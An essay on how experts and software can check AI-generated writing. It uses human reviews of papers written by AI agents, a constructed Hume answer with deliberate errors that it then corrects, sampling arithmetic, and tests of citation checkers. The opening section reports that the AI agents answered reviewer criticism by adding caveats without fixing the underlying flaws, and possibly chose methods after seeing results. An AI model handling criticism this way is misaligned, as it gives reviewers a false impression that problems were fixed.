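| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the data-change paper, objected most strongly to its reasoning. The agent had tried a few warning signals from inside the prediction model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Nguyen called this a "proof by example", since a few failures don't show that every other signal would fail. He also pointed out that the agent had compared its method with rival methods only on artificial changes to the data. On real changes, the method's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5.

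David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the agent had made choices after seeing the results. The traits seemed hand-picked, and one measure was potentially circular. He also found the text so dense and heavily hedged that he struggled to tell what the agent had done, even though the researchers had asked both agents to make their papers more readable. When automated reviewers criticised their work, the agents added caveats, often without fixing the underlying problem. The summaries of medical trials described earlier had the opposite fault of leaving out hedges.

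Both reviewers also praised the literature reviews, although the agents' papers had far fewer references than the originals (36 against 69 for one, and 16 against 52 for the other). They said the agents' initial ideas resembled their own early approaches. A less experienced reader might have taken the sensible ideas and competent engineering as signs that the conclusions were sound.

### Finding a fault and knowing how much it matters

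Each agent could send its finished paper to a separate copy of the model, which reviewed it using the NeurIPS form. None of the automated reviews recommended acceptance, and they found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. One pointed out that failures with six hand-designed statistics didn't establish the agent's general conclusion, which was essentially Nguyen's main objection.

The human reviewers were better at weighing the faults. The automated reviews listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as similarly important. Most of the automated reviews recommended a "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than either human gave. Kirgis and colleagues caution that these rejections don't show the automated reviewer could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

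Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI agent had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approaches to the questions. These biases could easily affect a score for originality, but they matter less for Nguyen's main objection, because any careful reader can see that a few failed attempts don't prove a general impossibility. When the researchers repeated the data-change experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures, though this agent did find and use real data.

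Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as reviewers partly because ordinary conference review is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Passing review is therefore weaker evidence that a paper's details are correct than readers may assume, whether a person or a model wrote it.

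### Writing a sentence and approving one

An author who has a model draft an essay is the first expert to check it. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argued in July 2026 that this check is weaker than it seems. He sees a large cognitive difference between "nodding along while reading something and actually productively generating a text", as quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*.

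He gives two reasons. Once a sentence is on the page, a reader can easily accept a word that is only roughly right, while a writer has to search for the right one. Experts are also unaware of some of the considerations that guide their word choice, so they may not notice when a model's wording doesn't reflect them.

The philosopher in the earlier example thinks that promises bind only when both parties are free to refuse. If a model drafts the sentence "Promises are binding agreements between free people," she might approve it because it mentions freedom and sounds like her view. But a free person can still make a promise at gunpoint, and on her view that promise doesn't bind. If she had written the sentence herself, she would probably have included the condition about refusing.

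Schwitzgebel uses this point in a broader argument about what to read. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers don't have time to check everything, so they need evidence about which texts deserve attention. He thinks knowing that an expert chose the words is stronger evidence than knowing that the expert merely approved them. He concludes that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions, though he doesn't oppose all use of models in writing.

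Schwitzgebel's claim about approving text is plausible, but it is a psychological claim and needs testing. All ten NASA scientists noticed misinterpretations of their own work, which is partial evidence against a strong version of the claim. However, the researchers had asked them to look for faults, whereas an author with a finished draft may mainly want to submit it. To test the claim directly, researchers could ask philosophers to write a paragraph stating their own view and, some weeks later, to correct a model's paragraph on the same view. If the philosophers left in statements that conflicted with their original paragraphs, and hadn't changed their minds, that would be good support for Schwitzgebel's claim.

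### Replies to Schwitzgebel

In the comments on Daily Nous, Dale Miller agreed that human authorship is useful evidence about an unpublished paper found online. But he thought publication in a journal such as *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it matters much less who wrote the paper. Another commenter answered that papers vary greatly in quality even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the subject more deeply than the reviewers. Miller accepted this for authors he already respects, but doubted that it gives much reason to prefer a paper by an unknown human.

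Eli Alshanetsky accepted the point about expert word choice but objected to requiring human authorship. He argued that without a public way to verify human authorship, journals would have to rely on authors' promises and editors' suspicions, which would favour people the editors already trust. Matthew Braham described a test in which his colleagues tried to identify AI-written hotel reviews and were right only 53% to 66% of the time. Another reader scored 75% and pointed out that hotel reviews are short and formulaic, so experts might do better with a long philosophical essay.

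Braham also questioned whether human judgement deserves so much trust. He had compared his marking of one ethics exam question with Claude's across 49 scripts and concluded that Claude had done better. He found that he had tired quickly, missed points, favoured neat handwriting and been too harsh or too lenient for stretches. This illustrates how an expert's attention can fail on a repetitive task. But the comparison was informal, and Claude had model answers based on his lectures, so it doesn't show that a model can judge an original argument.

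Braham argued that a convincing AI-written answer to a major philosophical problem would be worth reading, just as a proof of a famous conjecture would be. Patrick Lin replied that mathematicians can check a proof and reach a clear consensus, which philosophers usually can't. He also worried that people using AI could produce weak arguments faster than anyone could answer them. Both have a point, since philosophers can often check whether an argument is valid but need time to do so. Schwitzgebel's argument is about how to decide which texts deserve that time.

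Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*, an April 2026 blog post, gives a different reason for scholars to do their own writing. The post argues that scholars publish mainly so that knowledgeable peers can correct them. Writing out the connections between their ideas prepares scholars to see which belief needs to change when someone finds a mistake. The post responds to Daniel Kodsi, the editor of *The Philosophers' Magazine*, who regards AI as another writing aid, like an editor or a dictionary, and thinks that what matters is whether the text is true or useful.

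This is a good reason for authors to understand every step of what they publish, but a weaker reason for them to write every sentence themselves, since an author could study a model's draft until she could defend or correct each claim. Schwitzgebel worries that she will think she has done this when she has only found the draft agreeable.

Knowing that a model wrote a text can also change how experts read it. One commenter on Daily Nous had asked Claude to continue a half-written philosophy paper and found some of the reasoning hard to follow. The commenter would normally have assumed that a human author's difficult passage made sense and was worth the effort, but did not have that confidence in Claude. Such suspicion might help readers catch nonsense, but it could also lead them to dismiss a good argument that takes work to understand.

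## How to check a text step by step

An expert can approve a model's draft that she would never have written herself, as Schwitzgebel worried. A fixed procedure makes careless approval harder, because at each step she has to write something down, look something up or compare two texts. Most of the steps are older than language models. Editors check quotations against the original, historians ask who wrote a document, when and for what purpose (source criticism), and philosophers rewrite arguments as numbered premises. The NASA scientists' results suggest that a written list helps most with details that readers would otherwise skip.

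| Step | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| 1. Before reading, write down what a good answer must contain | An answer to a different question |
| 2. Split the text into single claims | A false detail inside a mostly true sentence |
| 3. Confirm that each reference and quotation exists | Invented references and quotations |
| 4. Open the cited passage and compare it with the claim | Unsupported citations and overgeneralisation |
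| 5. Check dates and period terms | Wrong dates and anachronism |
| 6. Restate the argument as numbered premises | Shifts in meaning and conclusions that don't follow |
| 7. Ask the model an altered version of the question | Overshadowing |
| 8. Compare the text with the list from step 1 | Omissions |

### A constructed answer about Hume

Suppose a student asks a model what David Hume argues in the "is-ought passage" and what it means for his view of moral judgements. The passage is the last paragraph of Book 3, Part 1, Section 1 of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, or 3.1.1 for short. The answer below is constructed and contains deliberate errors:

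> In Book 3 of the *Treatise* (1740), Hume notices that writers on morality slip from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be. He concludes, "From no fact whatever can a duty be deriv'd" (3.1.1). Hume called this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. As MacIntyre shows in "Hume on 'Is' and 'Ought'" (1959), the passage rules out every inference from facts to a moral conclusion. Since moral claims can't come from facts, they are neither true nor false. For Hume, then, moral claims are meaningless.

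Every person and title in it is real, the quotation has eighteenth-century spelling, and the conclusion seems to follow from what comes before.

### Listing what the answer needs

The list has to come first, because a fluent answer can make its own choice of topics look complete. For the student's question, an expert might write down:

- what Hume notices about other writers, and what he asks of them
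- that scholars disagree about whether he thought the step from "is" to "ought" was impossible
- how the passage fits the rest of 3.1.1, which is about the limits of reason
- where Hume himself thinks moral distinctions come from

Someone who knows only the famous paragraph can easily forget the last item, but the table of contents suggests it. The first part of Book 3 of Hume's *Treatise* has two sections, "Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason" and "Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense". An expert who is unsure of her list can also compare it with the headings of a good reference work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* has separate sections on the is-ought passage, on what a moral judgement is, and on the origin of the moral sentiments.

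The list should be short, with only the points without which the answer would mislead.

### Splitting the text into claims

The sentence about the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre contains a date, a description of his argument and an interpretation of Hume. The date is right, the description is wrong, and scholars dispute the interpretation. A single tick or cross for the whole sentence would hide this. The full answer contains at least nine claims:

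| Claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| Book 3 of the *Treatise* appeared in 1740 | A publication record |
| Hume notices that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" | The passage |
| The quoted sentence is in 3.1.1 | The whole of 3.1.1 |
| Hume used the name "naturalistic fallacy" | His text and the history of the term |
| MacIntyre published the article in 1959 | A catalogue or bibliography |
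| MacIntyre argues that the passage rules out every inference from facts to morals | His article |
| The passage does rule out every such inference | The passage and its interpreters |
| Moral claims are neither true nor false, because they can't come from facts | The argument |
| Hume regarded moral claims as meaningless | The argument and the rest of his account |

When splitting a text into claims, a checker should record whose view each claim is. A reader can test "Hume regarded moral claims as meaningless" against what Hume wrote, but his writings can't settle the philosophical thesis that moral claims are meaningless.

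### Confirming that references and quotations exist

Looking up a reference is quick, so it makes sense to check all of them. For example, *Alasdair MacIntyre's papers, 1950-1979*, from London Metropolitan University, confirms that "Hume on 'Is' and 'Ought'" is a real paper, published in the *Philosophical Review* in 1959 (volume 68, pages 451 to 468).

A matching title isn't enough to confirm a citation. Geoffrey Hunter published an article with almost the same title as MacIntyre's, *Hume on is and Ought* (1962), so a search by title alone could lead a checker to the wrong author. A citation whose details differ from the original publication may still be correct, because the work may have been reprinted. Botwinick's *Hume on Is-Ought* cites MacIntyre's article at pages 35 to 51 of a 1969 collection, which reprinted it. The author, year, journal and pages all need to belong to the same version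 of the work.

The quotation "From no fact whatever can a duty be deriv'd" needs a separate search in the full text of Hume's *Of Morals*, the third book of the *Treatise*. It is not in 3.1.1, where "duty" and "deriv'd" both occur but never in the same sentence. The is-ought passage contains neither "duty" nor "fact". A model could easily produce such a line from the section's title and common summaries of the passage.

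A quotation may be real even if a search for its exact words fails. Botwinick's transcription of the passage leaves out "the" before "vulgar systems" and modernises "wou'd" to "would", so a search of Hume's original for Botwinick's version of that sentence would fail. Jonathan Bennett's modernised edition of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (2008) changes much more. Bennett adds words of his own between small dots and shortens or drops passages he thinks are more trouble than they are worth. A student who quotes Bennett's wording as Hume's has made a mistake, but hasn't invented the quotation.

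It is therefore best to search for short, distinctive fragments, such as "small attention" or "altogether inconceivable", and then compare the whole sentence. If no fragment turns up, the checker can look for a passage with the same meaning. The closest passage in 3.1.1 is Hume's request that writers give a reason for a step that "seems altogether inconceivable". The invented sentence replaces this request with a flat denial. Scholars dispute whether Hume meant a flat denial, so the invented sentence does more damage than an ornamental quotation would.

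### Comparing the cited passage with the claim

In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Qu divides interpreters of the passage into two camps. One thinks Hume ruled out inferences from "is" to "ought", and the other thinks he raised difficulties for such inferences and overcame them himself. The first reading was standard until MacIntyre's 1959 article, which argued that it was too strong because Hume seems happy to make such inferences. The student's answer therefore cites MacIntyre for the reading he disputed.

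According to Botwinick, MacIntyre took "seems" in "seems altogether inconceivable" literally, while defenders of the standard reading took it as irony. He also took "deduction" to mean any kind of inference, while they took it to mean strict logical proof. On MacIntyre's reading, general agreement that an action serves the public interest can support the conclusion that someone ought to do it.

Qu and Botwinick both reject MacIntyre's reading of Hume, and critics may misdescribe a view they reject. A checker should therefore use their work to find the relevant pages of MacIntyre's article, then read the article itself. Qu and Botwinick agree about what MacIntyre argued even though they disagree with each other about Hume, which is some reassurance that they describe his argument accurately.

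Crediting authors with views they reject is a common mistake, because anyone who attacks a view has to describe it first. Hunter's article opens with the question of whether Hume thought factual propositions could never entail propositions about what people ought to do. Hunter answers "No", and names Hare, Ayer and Murdoch among those who thought otherwise. A reader who stopped at the question could credit Hunter with the view he rejects. It is therefore worth reading at least until the author has finished replying to the view, even if the first sentence seems to match the attribution.

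A genuine quotation can mislead in the same way. Just before the is-ought passage in the *Treatise*, Hume writes that when you call an action vicious, "you mean nothing, but that" you have a feeling of blame when you contemplate it. In modern English, this is "you mean only that". If a model quoted Hume as writing that "you mean nothing" when you make a moral judgement, the quoted words would be his but the report would be false. A checker could find those words with a search, but would have to read the rest of the sentence to see the error.

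The interpretation remains after the reference to MacIntyre is removed. According to Qu, its earlier defenders include R. M. Hare in 1952 and P. H. Nowell-Smith in 1957. But the student can't simply replace MacIntyre's name with Hare's, because most defenders of the standard reading think Hume ruled out only logical deductions from facts to morals, whereas the student's answer refers to every inference. Qu himself defends this broader claim, which also covers inferences that make a conclusion only probable, and he names Sturgeon as an ally. To cite Hare, the student would have to narrow the claim to deductions. Otherwise, the new reference would be another unsupported citation.

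The student's answer wrongly presents the broad reading as settled. The reading itself isn't an error, since a specialist has argued for it in detail.

### Checking dates and period terms

The date 1740 is right for Book 3 of Hume's *Treatise*. Mattey explains in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that Book 3 appeared nearly two years after the first two books, which are dated 1739. Some references give 1739 for the whole *Treatise*, and a checker shouldn't automatically mark this as wrong.

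The name "naturalistic fallacy" is an anachronism, because it comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), published 163 years after Book 3. Moore introduces the name in the chapter *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* with the words "I propose to call". Phrases like this are useful to search for because they show that an author is introducing a name, not borrowing one.

Replacing "Hume called this" with "philosophers later called this" would remove the anachronism but leave a second problem, because Moore was describing a different mistake. His example is the colour yellow. All yellow things may produce a certain kind of vibration in light, but that vibration isn't what we mean by "yellow". Philosophers may discover another property that all good things share, but Moore thought they were wrong to define "good" as that property. His complaint is about how a word is defined, while Hume's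 is about an unexplained step in an argument. The two are easy to confuse because both are warnings against drawing ethical conclusions from facts too quickly.

A later label is harmless if the writer makes clear that it came later. Hare and others use the name "Hume's Law" for the principle that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises, and a text can use it too, as long as it doesn't suggest that Hume used the name.

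Checkers can commit anachronisms too. A modern reader may assume that "deduction" in Hume's is-ought passage means a formal proof, but MacIntyre argues that Hume meant something looser. When an old text uses a word that now has a technical meaning, the checker should see how the author uses it elsewhere before deciding that a paraphrase is wrong.

### Restating the argument as numbered premises

The end of the student's answer contains this argument:

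1. No moral claim follows from factual claims alone.
2. So moral claims are neither true nor false.
3. So moral claims are meaningless.

To test a step, the checker writes down the missing premise that would make it valid and then looks for a counterexample to that premise. The step from 2 to 3 needs the premise "Whatever is neither true nor false is meaningless." The command "Close the door" is a counterexample, because it is neither true nor false but people understand it.

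The step from 1 to 2 needs a premise like "A claim that doesn't follow from claims of another kind is neither true nor false." But "My neighbour has a cat" doesn't follow from claims about the weather, and it is still either true or false. A more charitable premise would be "Only factual claims are true or false." The step then follows if moral claims aren't factual, but the answer gives no reason to think they aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar complaint by Francis Snare, who observes that on the standard reading Hume simply assumes that no purely factual proposition is itself evaluative.

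Hume uses the same method in a long footnote to 3.1.1. His target, whom Botwinick identifies as William Wollaston, traced all wrongdoing to the false beliefs that actions cause in other people. Hume replies that a thief whom nobody sees causes no false beliefs, and that people with a squint often cause them without doing anything wrong. He adds that even if Wollaston were right about the cause of wrongdoing, the argument would still lack a moral premise, because it doesn't explain why falsehood is wrong.

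The missing premise should come from the author's own writing if possible. Qu shows how to do this with Hume's attack on the "monkish virtues", such as celibacy, fasting and self-denial:

1. The monkish virtues are harmful and disagreeable to the people who have them and to others.
2. Whatever qualities are harmful and disagreeable in this way are vices.
3. So the monkish virtues are vices.

Hume states only the first premise and the conclusion, so a reader might think he derived a moral conclusion from a fact, which is the kind of case MacIntyre had in mind. But Qu finds support for the second premise in nearby passages of Hume's later book on morals, which say that personal merit consists in qualities that are useful or agreeable. Since the second premise is itself moral, Hume has not derived a moral conclusion from a fact alone. MacIntyre had considered this reply and rejected it because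 he thought such a premise would be only a "compressed definition". Two careful readers can therefore reconstruct the same argument differently, so a checker should record which premises she supplied herself.

She should also check that each term keeps its meaning from one premise to the next. Hume does this for the word "nature" in 3.1.2, where he distinguishes three senses of "natural", as opposed to miraculous, unusual or artificial. He then shows that the claim "virtue is natural and vice is unnatural" fails in all three.

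In the student's answer, "neither true nor false" needs a more careful verdict than "meaningless" does. Some scholars, including Antony Flew and Simon Blackburn, read Hume as thinking that moral judgements express feelings and don't state facts. If that reading is right, no facts entail a moral judgement. But the student argues in the other direction, inferring that moral judgements are neither true nor false because no facts entail them. A fair comment would be that the claim is a disputed reading of Hume and needs support from elsewhere in the *Treatise*.

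The Stanford Encyclopedia advises caution even about arguments that begin elsewhere, such as Hume's argument from the premises that morality moves us to act and that reason alone cannot. Hume concludes that moral judgements are not products of reason alone. But he thinks the same of many ordinary beliefs, because some come directly from the senses, and those beliefs can be true or false. As for "meaningless", Hume says what a moral judgement means in his sentence about the feeling of blame.

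### Asking an altered question

If the checker has access to a model, she can change the question in a way that should change the answer. For the Hume example, she could use two versions of the same case:

- A writer argues that fasting harms the people who do it, so it is a vice. On the standard reading, does Hume's is-ought passage count against this argument?
- A writer argues that fasting harms the people who do it, and that whatever harms the people who do it is a vice, so fasting is a vice. On the standard reading, does the passage count against this argument?

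The answer should be yes to the first and no to the second, because the second argument already has a moral premise. That premise may well be false, but that is a separate objection. A model that answers yes to both is probably giving the stock answer about "is" and "ought" without checking the premises.

Each version of the question should go into a new conversation without the original answer, so that the model can't stay consistent with it. To avoid sycophancy, the checker should ask "What does MacIntyre argue in his 1959 article?" rather than "Doesn't MacIntyre defend the standard reading?"

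This step tests the model, not the text. A wrong answer is a reason to examine the related paragraphs more closely, but a right answer doesn't correct errors in the existing paragraph. The step is useful only when the checker knows how the change should affect the answer.

### Looking for what is missing

The checker now returns to the list she made before reading. The student's answer covers what Hume noticed about other writers. It leaves out the disagreement among scholars and the passage's connection with reason, although Hume ends by saying that reason does not perceive the distinction between vice and virtue.

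The most serious omission is Hume's own account in 3.1.2, where he writes that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". Virtue gives us an agreeable impression when we contemplate it, and vice an uneasy one. He considers the objection that lifeless objects can also please us, and so would seem to be virtuous. He replies that there are different kinds of pleasure. Good wine and good music both please us, but nobody calls the wine harmonious. The moral kind arises only when we consider a character in general, without regard to our own interests, so we can respect an enemy's good qualities even though they harm us.

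A reader who knew this account would be unlikely to accept the conclusion that Hume thought moral claims were meaningless. A good test of whether an omission matters is whether adding the missing material would change the conclusion or a reader's confidence in it. If it would, the text needs that material.

Whether it matters also depends on the question. In 1960 Arthur Prior raised a well-known problem for Hume's Law. Consider the claim "Either grass is yellow or Donald is malicious." If this is a moral claim, it follows from the factual claim that grass is yellow. If it isn't, then adding the fact that grass isn't yellow gives the moral conclusion that Donald is malicious. Either way, a moral claim seems to follow from non-moral ones. Qu calls the problem deep but sets it aside, because he is asking what Hume meant and Hume is unlikely to have considered anything like it. The student's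 answer can leave it out for the same reason, but an essay on whether Hume's Law is true would have to address it.

This step matters most for famous passages. Millican (2023), in *Hume*, argues that people often caricature Hume's moral theory without realising it, partly because readers remember his striking lines better than the subtleties around them. Models train on text that repeats those lines, so they may well make the same mistake. Reading the paragraph before a famous quotation and the section after it is a quick precaution.

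After these checks, a corrected answer might read:

> At the end of *Treatise* 3.1.1 (1740), Hume observes that writers on morality move without explanation from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, and he asks them to give a reason for this step. Hare (1952) and others read him as denying that anyone can deduce a moral conclusion from facts alone. MacIntyre (1959) disputes this reading, partly because Hume seems to draw such conclusions himself. The passage supports Hume's view that reason alone doesn't discover vice and virtue. In 3.1.2 he traces the distinction to feelings of pleasure and uneasiness that arise when we consider a character apart from our own interests.

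### How many claims to check

A long essay may contain far more claims than anyone has time to check. Suppose it has 80 and four of them are wrong. The checker chooses 20 at random. Since 60 of the 80 claims are outside her sample, the first wrong claim has a 60/80 chance of being among them. If it is, 59 of the remaining 79 places are outside the sample, so the second wrong claim has a 59/79 chance, and so on. The chance that she misses all four is

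(60/80) × (59/79) × (58/78) × (57/77) ≈ 0.31

With a sample of 40, it is

(40/80) × (39/79) × (38/78) × (37/77) ≈ 0.06

The same calculation for other numbers gives these chances of finding no errors at all:

| Claims checked, out of 80 | 1 wrong | 4 wrong | 8 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 58% | 33% |
| 20 | 75% | 31% | 9% |
| 40 | 50% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 25% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |

A random sample is better for judging how reliable a text is than for correcting it. If ten of the 80 claims were wrong, a sample of 20 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none of them, so a sample without errors is fairly good evidence that fewer than ten claims are wrong, but weak evidence that all are right. If four are wrong, a sample of 20 contains one of them on average, and correcting it leaves three in the essay. An error in the sample is therefore a reason to check more claims as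 well as correct that one.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the checker recognises every error in it. The first 20 claims are not a random sample, and the errors may all be in a later section on a less familiar subject. If the checker noticed only half of the errors she looked at, her chance of finding none in a sample of 20 would rise from 31% to 58%.

### What a sample can't find

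Checking a sample of the 80 claims, or even all of them, doesn't test for omissions, because an omission is not one of the claims. In the Hume example, someone could correct every sentence in the student's answer and still never learn that 3.1.2 exists.

A checker can miss a faulty overall argument in a similar way, because the fault lies in how the claims fit together. If an essay contradicts itself, she needs to see both conflicting claims. A random sample of 20 of 80 claims includes a particular pair only about 6% of the time (20/80 × 19/79), and a sample of 40 about 25% of the time. The checker has to read the whole essay to find such conflicts, even if she verifies only some of its claims.

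### Which claims to check first

To find the claims that the conclusion depends on, the checker can imagine that each claim is false and ask whether the conclusion still follows. The argument about Hume would not change if Book 3 had appeared in 1741, but it would lose its starting point if Hume never ruled out inferences from facts to morals. The invented quotation and the reference to MacIntyre therefore need checking before the date.

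Restating the argument makes it easy to identify the claims its conclusion depends on, which are the premises and the evidence for them. When time is short, it makes sense to do this step early, even though it comes sixth in the full procedure. The checker can then verify all of these claims and a random sample of the rest.

Giving priority to the premises makes errors in the other claims easier to miss. Suppose the conclusion depends on 12 of the 80 claims, and the checker examines those 12 plus a random 20 of the other 68. If the four errors are all among the 68, she has a 24% chance of missing every one. A purely random sample of 32 claims would miss them all only 12% of the time. But it would also have a 60% chance of leaving out any given premise, and a false premise can undermine the whole conclusion. For most scholarly purposes, it is reasonable to risk missing a few wrong dates in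 order to check every premise.

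## Checking with software and with other models

Software can do much of the work of looking up every reference in a long essay, and some of the work of comparing every claim with its source. A model can also judge whether an argument is good, but those judgments are less reliable than either of these checks because no database entry or passage can settle them.

### How a reference checker works

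Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, describe a tool of the same name that checks a reference list in four stages:

1. A model reads the PDF and splits each reference into title, authors, journal or conference, year and any link.
2. The tool looks for the reference in a store of those it has already verified.
3. If the store has no match, the tool searches the web, reads the top results and has a model compare them with the reference.
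4. If the reference is still unconfirmed, the tool looks for the official record on sites such as Google Scholar and publishers' pages, and the model compares again.

At the last two stages, a reference passes only if every field matches the record. The rules are strict about titles and looser about authors' names, and they allow for a preprint that a journal published later. A reference can therefore fail because the work doesn't exist or because one detail of a real work is wrong. The second stage is less strict and accepts any reference whose similarity to a stored one is above 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, so a title with one altered word might pass.

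Shi and colleagues tested the tool on references from real papers, alongside several chatbots and GPTZero, a commercial checker.

| Checker | Bad references caught, out of 467 | Genuine references wrongly flagged, out of 2,889 |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 444 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 | 1,379 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 | 412 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 | 756 |
| GPTZero | 338 | 1,358 |

GPT-5.2 flagged almost half of these genuine references, though it had flagged none of the 3,586 in an earlier test with cleaner data. When Shi and colleagues looked into the chatbots' poor results, they found that the chatbots didn't reliably search the web even when told to. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the works in a bibliography exist may therefore get an answer from the model's memory, which is also where invented references come from.

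CiteAudit's developers also built the test, and independent results for similar tools are worse. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five other tools on 104 references they had checked by hand.

| Tool | Bad references missed, out of 33 | Genuine references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
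| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

Even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 28% of the genuine references. The references came from only three documents, one of which supplied 26 of the 33 bad ones, so the ranking of the tools could easily change with other texts.

A tool's results also depend on the kind of error in the test. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested Hallucinator too, using bad references that were real ones with a single altered field, often the year or the journal. Hallucinator missed 873 of the 1,156 bad references but flagged only 31 of 1,023 genuine ones. It relies mainly on the title and authors, so it would miss many of these changes.

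### Why genuine references fail

Some false alarms come from errors in extracting references from the PDF. If the software runs two references together or cuts off half a title, it searches for a work that nobody cited. Badalova and Mayr list such extraction errors, along with gaps in the databases, among the main limits of the tools they tried.

The gaps matter most for scholarship outside recent English-language science. CSPaper, which makes a reference checker, warns in *Reference Validity Check* that "unverified" doesn't mean fake. It says common reasons for a failed match include older sources, obscure venues and items that no database has indexed. Zhao and colleagues add non-English journals and media outlets. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch (2026) that references often lack DOIs, the permanent identifiers that many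 publishers give to articles, and that simple tools can produce false positives.

A search can miss a real article, especially one from a Chinese journal. OpenAlex, a free database that many of these tools use, stores each title in only one language, according to *Beyond openness* (2025), so a reference with the English title may not match a record with the Chinese one. The researchers had to search for both. Matching by DOI would solve the problem, but only 72% of the articles in their comparison had a DOI in the Chinese database Wanfang, and OpenAlex sometimes lists the wrong one. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) found that OpenAlex's coverage of Chinese papers is incomplete and uneven over time, with similar problems for other countries where English isn't the main language.

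Philosophers and historians also cite books, reprints and archives. A student who correctly cites the 1969 reprint of MacIntyre's article on Hume could get a false warning about the year and page numbers. A merchant's inventory from 1640 may have only an archive's shelf mark, and scholarly databases are unlikely to list it. The tests by Shi and colleagues and by Li and colleagues drew largely on scientific papers, so false alarms are probably more common in a history bibliography than in those tests.

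Li and colleagues deal with some of these cases by adding a third verdict, "potential", to "real" and "hallucinated". Their tool, CiteTracer, uses it for name variants such as "Kate" for "Katherine", for blog posts and other non-academic sources, and for details that no public record confirms or contradicts. CiteTracer labeled all 271 such references in the test correctly, but GPT-5.5 labeled 174 of them "hallucinated".

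GPT-5.5's answers were more reasonable than this suggests. In 180 of the 271 references, the researchers had made up a volume number, publisher or similar detail for a real work. They chose details that no database records, so a checker had no evidence that they were false. "Potential" therefore means that a person should check the reference, which may turn out to be right or wrong.

### What a flag is worth

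Most references in most papers are genuine, so a checker with a low false-alarm rate can still flag more genuine references than bad ones. In its test on real papers, CiteAudit caught 95% of the bad references and wrongly flagged about 5% of the genuine ones. Zhao and colleagues estimated that in August 2025, 0.39% of arXiv references and 1.91% of SSRN references were invented. If CiteAudit did equally well on 10,000 references from each site at those rates, it would flag about 37 invented and 500 genuine references from arXiv, and about 181 invented and 490 genuine ones from SSRN.

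| | arXiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references | 39 | 191 |
| Invented references flagged | 37 | 182 |
| Genuine references flagged | 514 | 506 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 7% | 26% |

These shares are a little pessimistic, because CiteAudit also finds real works with a wrong detail, which Zhao and colleagues' estimates mostly leave out. Even so, rejecting every paper with a flagged reference would punish many careful authors. Editors could use the flags to decide which references to check by hand, which would save a great deal of time because they would check about 550 references instead of 10,000.

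*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, is a good model for that second look. The researchers' suspicious entries included 239 whose titles matched nothing in the database Semantic Scholar. They removed those with a credible publication record, and a second reviewer searched for the rest in databases, on publishers' pages and on the open web. They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid record and it contained details they could show to be false, not just a missing journal name.

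The *Lancet* audit team wants automated reference checks before peer review, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. This seems sensible as long as a person checks the references the software flags. Li and colleagues set the same condition for their own tool, because a wrong verdict could damage an author's reputation, and even a real error in a reference isn't proof of misconduct.

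All these tools test whether a work exists and whether its details are right. They would pass the reference to MacIntyre's article in the student's answer about Hume, even though the answer cited the article for the opposite of what it argues.

### Checking claims against their sources

A claim checker is meant to catch errors like the one about MacIntyre. It splits the text into single claims, retrieves passages that may be relevant to each one, and uses a model to assess whether the passages support it. The answer about Hume illustrates how each stage can fail.

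The answer ends with "For Hume, then, moral claims are meaningless." If the software shortens this to "moral claims are meaningless", the claim is no longer attributed to Hume. The software may then find a twentieth-century philosopher who held that view and mark the claim as supported.

Retrieval can go wrong even when the software has the right article. Hunter's paper opens with a question about the reading he rejects. Software that looks for sentences similar to the claim would probably select that question, but the passage it selects might not include his answer. If the article is behind a paywall, the software may have only other people's summaries.

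The final decision is hardest when a passage supports only part of a claim, such as the date of MacIntyre's article but not the description of his argument.

In the tests described earlier, the checking models agreed with people on 87.9% of verdicts (Fan and colleagues) and 76% (Hirsch and colleagues). Even at the higher rate, a human checker would dispute about ten of the model's verdicts on an essay with 80 claims. If the essay had only four errors and the human checker was always right, at least six of those ten verdicts would be false alarms.

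Human checkers make mistakes too, but they may be different from the mistakes models make. Zhao and colleagues warn that measuring errors with a system built on models can bring the models' biases into the results, which is one reason they audited references rather than claims.

A claim checker is most useful if it shows the passage behind each verdict. The reader can then compare the claim with the passage in seconds and treat the verdict as a suggestion about where to look first. Showing the passage helps less when the verdict is "supported", because readers are less likely to open it. A claim checker also misses omissions, as does any check that starts from the sentences in a text.

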